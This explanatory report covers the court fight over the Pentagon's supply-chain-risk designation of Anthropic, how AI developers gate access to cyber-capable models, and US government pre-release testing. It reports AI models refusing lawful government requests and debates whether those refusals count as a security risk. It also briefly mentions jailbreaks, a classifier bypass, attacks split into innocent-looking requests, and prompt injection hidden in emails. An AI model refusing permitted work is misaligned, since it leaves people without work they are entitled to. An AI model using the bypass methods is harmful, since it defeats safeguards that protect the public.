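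Katsas accepted Lin's conclusion that Anthropic had no bad motive, and did not dispute that Section 3252 requires one. But Section 4713 covers "any person", which can include a well-meaning American company. The question was then whether Anthropic might "manipulate" Claude. The majority took that word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to the rehearing petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

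Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which counts as manipulation under that definition because a refusal denies the user a function of the product. Katsas therefore regarded manipulation by Anthropic as a "certainty", not just a risk. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", as RedState quotes him, but the statute made them irrelevant.

Katsas then considered whether the Pentagon had good grounds for concern. Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. The refusals involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence, according to PJ Media. The disagreement about the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that a defence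 system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" because Anthropic was able and willing to enforce its contract through training.

This is hard to reconcile with the evidence in California that Anthropic could not enforce the two bans on a model already in use. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The Pentagon would still test any new version first. Those tests would probably reveal a model that refused every request about autonomous weapons, but they might miss one that refused only in rare circumstances.

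Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon could have ended its contract without the stigma of a security finding. The majority was sceptical, noting that the company's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. The majority reasoned that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much. It also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude, according to the National Law Review.

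The two courts also disagreed about the lack of advance warning. Lin held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to see the case against it and respond before the designation, since the government had shown no urgency. Katsas considered prompt notice and a fair chance to object afterwards sufficient. His opinion deferred more to the executive throughout. He wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

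### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had taken the word "manipulate" out of context. The phrase "or otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in line with the specific items before it. Read that way, "manipulate" means something subversive or deceptive and does not cover openly building safety limits into a product.

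Her practical objection was that any contractor who enforced a lawful restriction in good faith could now have to choose between giving in to the secretary and being labelled a security threat. She was already unpersuaded at the hearing in May, when she told the lawyers, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

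The text partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others don't all require a bad motive. It also included "extract data", which a supplier can do for innocent reasons. But if "manipulate" covers every deliberate choice about how a product works, the words about sabotage and malice add almost nothing. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) makes a related criticism, that the majority relied on a dictionary while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

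### Trying both readings on another supplier

Suppose a company sells the Pentagon software that plans supply convoys and limits drivers to 14 hours without rest. Military lawyers advise that longer shifts are legal, and the secretary asks the company to remove the limit. The company refuses because it thinks exhausted drivers will crash.

Under the majority's reading, the company has manipulated its product because it deliberately built in a limit that denies the Pentagon a lawful function. Its concern for the drivers does not matter. The secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work. After the Anthropic ruling, a wish for a clean break might satisfy a court on the second point.

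Under Henderson's reading, the company poses no supply chain risk, because it neither hid the limit nor tried to subvert anything. The Pentagon could switch to another program, but it could not use Section 4713 to prevent a contractor from using this one to plan military deliveries.

Suppose instead that the company had secretly programmed the software to misdirect convoys for operations its managers opposed. Both readings would cover that. A supplier that openly warns it will switch off the program during any operation it dislikes is a harder case. The majority's reading clearly covers this supplier. Henderson's might too, since sabotage need not be secret, but if that reading strictly required deception, the Pentagon would have only its ordinary contract powers to deal with a serious danger.

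The majority's reading has the opposite problem, because it covers common business practices. The National Law Review gives the examples of an online software provider that can cut off a customer for non-payment and a developer that can send out updates. Either could "deny" or "manipulate" a product's function in the majority's sense. Officials may never designate such companies, but the definition alone would not prevent it. The definition would also cover other AI developers that train their models to refuse some requests, including those that accepted the all-lawful-uses term.

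### Was the exclusion retaliation?

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for its speech. To prove retaliation in Lin's court, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could then win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

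Lin found direct evidence of motive in the officials' statements. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The threat of designation came only after the negotiations became public, and the ban came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic.

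The government replied that Anthropic's contract position, not its speech, had caused the break, and pointed out that it had kept negotiating after the company's public statements. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the continued negotiations. If Michael thought a deal was close on 4 March, the day after the designation, the disagreement over terms could not explain why the Pentagon had just declared Anthropic a security threat. She also noted that the government was discussing sensitive uses of Mythos that spring. According to press reports in her record, the Pentagon's own National Security Agency was already deploying it.

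The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. The Pentagon had tolerated the company's campaigning on AI safety for years and kept pursuing a contract after Amodei published articles calling for limits. The majority attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's rejection of a term the department considered essential. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) takes its title from this holding.

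The courts disagreed partly because they were judging different measures. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott that reached into private business, neither of which the Pentagon needed to protect its own systems. The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon supply chains, which fits a dispute over contract terms more closely. A judge could therefore call the wider measures retaliation and still uphold the narrower one.

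That explanation is incomplete, because Lin also found retaliation in the Section 3252 designation, which Hegseth signed on the same day as the one under Section 4713. Michael's memo lists both Anthropic's terms and its behaviour in the press as reasons for the growing risk. Since the motives look mixed, the claim depends on whether the Pentagon would have excluded a company that refused the same term quietly. Lin thought the government had failed to prove that it would have, though the majority's account implies it.

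### The commander's case and the supplier's case

A commander who builds a plan around a tool needs to know that it will work. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called it "deeply sobering" that AI models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he objects to a supplier selling the military an essential tool while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

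Anthropic reportedly offered to consider exceptions to its ban by telephone. This would have made the ban more flexible, but an officer might have had to wait for a company's answer during an attack. The meanings of "mass surveillance" and "autonomous" warfare are also open to argument, and the two sides could discover in the middle of an operation that they understood the terms differently.

The known refusals are weaker evidence for the Pentagon's position than they appear. In one case that the government cited repeatedly, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Such refusals come from a model's safety training, not from contractual bans on surveillance or weapons. Even if Anthropic had accepted all lawful uses, its model might still have refused some lawful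 requests. To get a predictable tool, the Pentagon would need testing and a version adapted to its work, as well as a broader contract.

Anthropic bases its case on its knowledge of how its models fail. Amodei told Michael that the company's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations. Anthropic did not believe Claude could carry out autonomous warfare reliably, given the consequences of a mistake. On this view, removing the ban would replace a limit that commanders knew about in advance with errors they could not foresee.

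Anthropic's objection to surveillance is only partly about reliability. It warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but it also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models would weaken the case against autonomous weapons, which depends on error rates, but would strengthen this second argument about surveillance, because a more capable model can monitor more people at less cost.

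The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and Congress, not a supplier, should decide what the law permits. Amodei did not claim a right to make military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found Anthropic's terms unacceptable. Switching would have met the commander's need for a tool without restrictions, provided another model was good enough. But it would not have addressed the government's concern, raised in the California case, about Claude inside products that the Pentagon buys from other contractors. Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules already include ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

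### What has happened since September

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or the full court (rehearing en banc) reconsider the ruling. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's notice requirements, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on fair procedure, and that the judges ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

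A week later Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, joined other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians in urging the court to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the government opposed the request, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

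The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but they indicate that a 2-to-1 ruling for the government may not survive.

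In California, Lin's permanent injunction remains in place. The government had appealed her provisional order in April, but both sides asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to wait for the ruling from Washington. While the lawsuits continued, Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss government use of Mythos, in talks Anthropic called "productive and constructive". The Vanguard USA noted that a Senate bill deals with incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

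### What contractors must do

Defence contractors must keep treating the exclusion as binding. The September ruling does not itself change any company's contract. The exclusion applies to contractors through a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, which forbids them to supply or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". It can also apply through agency instructions, contract changes that name Anthropic, and requests to certify that they do not use its products.

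A contractor therefore has to find out where it uses Claude, including in other companies' software. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises companies to check the scope of any certification before signing it. By signing a broadly worded form, a company might confirm that it does not use Claude at all, which is more than the clause requires.

A contractor that uses Claude to write targeting software for the Pentagon plainly breaches the clause. It is less clear whether the clause covers a company-wide accounting program that uses Claude, or a general office tool open to staff who spend part of their time on a defence project. The National Law Review expects some contractors to remove Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the question.

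A defence contractor may still use Claude for an unrelated commercial customer if it can keep that work separate from its Pentagon work. Section 4713 lets the Pentagon control work done for it, and Lin's injunction blocks Hegseth's wider order against all business with Anthropic. For a small firm with one computer system and one team, separating the work may cost more than switching to another model.

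## How do AI companies decide who may use their strongest models?

The Pentagon had enough power to dispute its supplier's terms, but most customers must accept the developer's terms. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the public a version of each model with strong safeguards, and they vet people and organisations that want a version that refuses fewer requests. They designed this vetting mainly for computer security, where attackers and defenders need the same skills.

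### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Most large programs contain vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker steal data or take control of a computer. Developers fix a vulnerability by writing a patch, which protects users only after they install it. Until recently, few people had the expertise to find serious vulnerabilities and write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, could do both better than all but the most skilled humans, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Within a few weeks the company had used it to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning,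 so other developers' models would probably gain them too as they improved.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because it believed that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for such a model. It gave access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, whose eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

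Partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as looking for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

Organisations outside the group spent the next two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organisations whose software many others rely on. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new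 organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program and moved Glasswing members into the top tier. An independent researcher with a paid Claude subscription can now apply to use newer Mythos models for defensive work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Six months earlier, only about 50 organisations could use Mythos.

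### Identity checks and tiers

OpenAI relied on applications from the start. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people prove their identity and then use its models for security work with fewer refusals. The company Persona checks a photo of the applicant's government ID, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026).

A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to accept more security requests, for the most thoroughly vetted users. OpenAI argues in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective and increasingly automated checks to replace individual decisions. But applicants for the best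 tools still had to fill in a separate form, as Willison pointed out, so in practice OpenAI was still choosing who got them.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on 7 May. It had trained the model mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not expect it to be much better at security work than the ordinary GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Verified users could already use the ordinary model to analyse malicious software and check patches. The Cyber version would also help with simulated attacks that the target had authorised.

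That month OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider security initiative. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as more open than Anthropic's programme but still carefully restricted. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI divided access into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for more advanced and offensive tasks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

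The table compares the companies' current tiers, using Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and the Daybreak help page from OpenAI.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Identity check; organisations must also confirm basic login security |
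| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Background checks, company-controlled devices and proof of experience |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised simulated attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Stricter device security and a joint review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Responding to attacks, reviewing code, checking patches | Adults, businesses and governments | Identity and trust checks |
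| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security tests and controlled research | Organisations | Separate approval, and a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

OpenAI is more cautious than Anthropic with its newest models. All three Anthropic tiers include Mythos 5.2, but OpenAI reduces refusals on its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, only for Red users. Blue users get the model with its standard safeguards.

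A criminal can get around an identity check by stealing an approved user's account, so OpenAI requires logins that resist phishing (tricking people into revealing their passwords) for its most permissive models. Anthropic will extend a similar rule to its lowest tier on 15 December. Both companies also limit what approved users can do for others. A security firm needs separate permission from Anthropic to use its special access for clients, and the clients may not send their own requests to the model. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and election interference.

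In April OpenAI vetted government applicants the same way as commercial customers, a source told Axios (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*). OpenAI showed GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 US federal security staff and began briefing the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). Governments now have their own application form.

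Anthropic asks government and company teams for similar evidence before it lets them simulate attacks. Both must give the team's name, leader and approximate size, confirm that someone with authority approves each test, and show evidence of skill. A company must also prove that it has an established security programme.

### One model, two products

By June, Anthropic thought its safeguards were good enough to release most of what it had withheld from the public in April. The public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 cost the same and differ mainly in their classifiers.

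Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts at distillation. The user gets a notice whenever the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Suppose an engineer at a water company sends three requests. She first asks for a summary of a supply contract, and the new model answers whether she uses Fable 5 or Mythos 5. She then asks it to search the company's billing software for vulnerabilities. Fable 5 would probably pass this request to Opus 4.8, an older model, while Mythos 5 would do the work. Finally, she asks a detailed chemistry question. Opus 4.8 might answer this one even if she uses Mythos 5, because approval for security work does not remove the other safeguards. Anthropic set up separate access for biology researchers, which removes the chemistry and biology safeguards but keeps the cybersecurity ones.

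Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless to reduce the chance that a dangerous one gets through. It calls this a "safety margin" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). At launch, its classifiers interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they could interrupt security researchers much more often than accountants.

The safeguards did well in early tests, though no one expects them to stop every jailbreak. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for flaws, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. In June, the US government restricted both models after a reported bypass. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

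With these models, Anthropic began keeping all requests and answers for 30 days, including those of business customers. An attacker can split a job into small requests that each look innocent, so reviewers may need to see them together to recognise the attack. Anthropic says that it doesn't train models on this data, that it logs every time a person looks at it, and that it deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

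Businesses with confidential data objected to data retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs the safety checks on data in the customer's own storage. It was not yet available when Mythos 5.2 launched in November. In the meantime, some verified security customers could keep their existing exemptions from data retention, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

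### Country and ownership rules

Both companies also restrict access by location. Neither offers its models in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and in July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from countries it does not serve.

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies controlled from such countries, wherever they operate. The ban covers any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic would therefore refuse a software firm in Singapore if a Chinese company owned 60% of it. It could also refuse a firm with a 40% Chinese shareholder if that shareholder controlled the firm in another way.

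People can evade these rules by connecting through another country or buying access from a reseller. Anthropic acknowledged in June that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The identity checks for security users give both companies better information, but about far fewer people. Anthropic has also found large-scale attempts to distil Claude in authoritarian countries, a related problem that Fable 5's distillation safeguard deals with.

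### The argument for a head start

Defenders need time because, after someone finds a flaw, the software's developers must confirm it and write a patch, and then users have to install it. An attacker can skip these steps and may need only one unpatched flaw. By convention, a researcher who discovers a flaw waits to publish the details until 90 days have passed or until about 45 days after a patch becomes available, whichever comes first.

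Another assumption in the argument is that a general release would create many more attackers. A criminal with little expertise could attempt attacks that previously required a specialist. Government hacking groups already employ specialists, so they would gain mainly speed and scale. Restricting the model therefore offers the most protection against people who could not carry out such attacks without it.

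Anthropic also expected its advantage to be temporary. In June 2026 it predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public would have achieved little if competitors had been only a week behind.

Suppose defenders take a month to find and confirm a flaw, two weeks to patch it and three months to get most users to install the patch. That adds up to four and a half months, so if attackers get a comparable model after six months, most users will already be protected. But if it takes a year to get most users to install the patch, most will still be exposed at six months, however quickly the model found the flaw.

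### What defenders have found and fixed

By late May, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or the model considered serious, according to the first progress update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times faster. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times the number it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

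Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteer maintainers. By the May update, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

The latest totals from Anthropic (2026), dated 2 November, cover flaws of every severity found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

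| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

So maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. They had patched 421 by around the start of September, so they were fixing roughly 100 a month. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years. This estimate is rough because some reports are wrong, some flaws don't need fixing, and Anthropic may not hear about every patch. But it is far longer than the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic expected defenders to have.

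The figures may also overstate the danger of what Claude found. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Garrity also found just 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed records, although Anthropic claimed 421 in its summary. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but his comparison uses Anthropic's published data. He still considers AI very useful for finding flaws.

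Companies have also used Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's public models, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed by November. Anthropic attributes this difference to the companies mostly repairing their own code, while open-source fixes have to go through volunteers. More staff to review and write patches might therefore help open-source projects more than a stronger model would.

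### Objections to company gatekeeping

Anthropic and OpenAI influence competition among security firms by choosing which ones can use their strongest models. A firm with Mythos may find flaws and build products that firms without it cannot match. Axios called the two developers "kingmakers" and noted that they could limit dangerous abilities while still making money from them.

OpenAI's approach is to use objective criteria and admit many more defenders. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that offering different levels of access would let organisations such as local water utilities use advanced tools. Anthropic has also moved in this direction. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools.

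Open applications make access fairer, but the companies still write the criteria and judge the applicants. Anthropic can reduce or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic makes that decision too. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such large security projects.

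Another objection is that attackers already have capable tools. When Anthropic investigated the bypass of Fable 5 in June, it found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Restricting Mythos could not have kept that ability from attackers. However, the vulnerabilities were routine, so the result is little evidence of how these models would perform on the hardest tasks, where Anthropic claims Mythos has an advantage.

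Defenders may also have too little time to fix the flaws they find. In a joint report covered by CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance and two other security organisations warned that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm organisations in the near term. The backlog of open-source flaws supports this warning and makes it less likely that a few months' head start will make software safe. But it also makes an early public release without safeguards more dangerous, because attackers would find so many flaws still open.

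### Withholding models voluntarily

Developers sometimes withhold a model from the public without a government order, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's Daybreak help page now lists GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but the Astra line skips from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released to the public in mid-November.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own research into AI capabilities.

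In April, Anthropic withheld a single model because of its hacking ability. The new pause covers every frontier model the company develops and lasts until it decides its filters are good enough. Competitors can still release their models, so the public may get similar abilities from another company before the pause ends.

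## How does the US government examine models before release?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and later released Fable 5 based on its own tests. US officials have two ways to examine such models before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluates unreleased models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Executive Order 14409 added a separate process in June 2026. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling.

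### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. When the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, Lutnick criticised regulation "used under the guise of national security", but the centre's core work stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Department of Commerce told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations. Its tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

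Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, at which point every major American frontier developer was taking part. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover joint research and tests before and after release. Experts from other agencies can join an evaluation or comment on it through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which is useful when the test questions are secret.

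By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

Developers can reduce the safeguards on a test version to different degrees. For example, they can switch off the filters around a model but keep the refusals it learned in training. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 this way when it measured their abilities for a July 2026 report. Because the models could still refuse tasks, their scores may slightly understate what they could do without safeguards. When CAISI tests how well a public model resists misuse, it keeps the same filters that ordinary customers get.

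### What the published evaluations found

Most of CAISI's recent public reports are about Chinese open-weight models. NIST released the first, on DeepSeek, in September 2025, and noted that Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. In a second report, in November, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American models.

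The report of May 2026 on DeepSeek V4 Pro explains how CAISI compares models. It ran nine tests in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model is like a student with an ability θ, and each task is like an exam question with a difficulty δ. The method assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

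1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI calculates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

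According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. A developer can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, but is much less able to train on private ones. CAISI also committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests.

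CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the clearest public comparison of a Chinese model with Mythos Preview. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
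| PortBench | Rewrite software tools in another programming language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

The models scored about the same on the science test but very differently on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview was far ahead at turning a known flaw into a working attack, which supports Anthropic's decision to treat it differently. But GPT-5.5 did at least as well on the puzzles, and OpenAI had already released it to the public, although with filters that CAISI's test version lacked.

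CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on 16 June 2026. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a known jailbreak. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that had no malicious wording, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. None of 31 publicly known attacks that hide instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents succeeded in hijacking it.

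These reports cover models that anyone could already download. They show CAISI's methods, but not what it told American developers about unreleased models or whether any developer changed anything as a result. NIST says the agreements lead to "voluntary product improvements", but its announcement gives no examples.

### A small centre under pressure

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Anthropic offered Glasswing partners free use of Mythos Preview worth up to ten times CAISI's annual budget. No law makes CAISI permanent, so an administration can rename or reorganise it without a vote in Congress. Some members of Congress have proposed such a law.

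CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, became its director. He had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic to take the job, but he held it for only four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials had objected to his past at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. His replacement, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

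In June, White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The instruction did not stop CAISI's testing, which the Journal's sources expected to continue internally.

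Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and alerts American businesses to security flaws in Chinese models. He wanted CAISI to work alongside the NSA and to publish its research "to the extent possible".

The pause was not complete, as CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 findings on 17 July. This may be because evaluating a Chinese model that is already public reveals less about American capabilities than reporting on an unreleased American model would. In August members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press said the centre had stopped publishing its research. The July assessment is still the latest news item on NIST's page for the centre under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation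 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The page replaces "AI" with "SI" throughout the centre's mandate but leaves its main duties the same.

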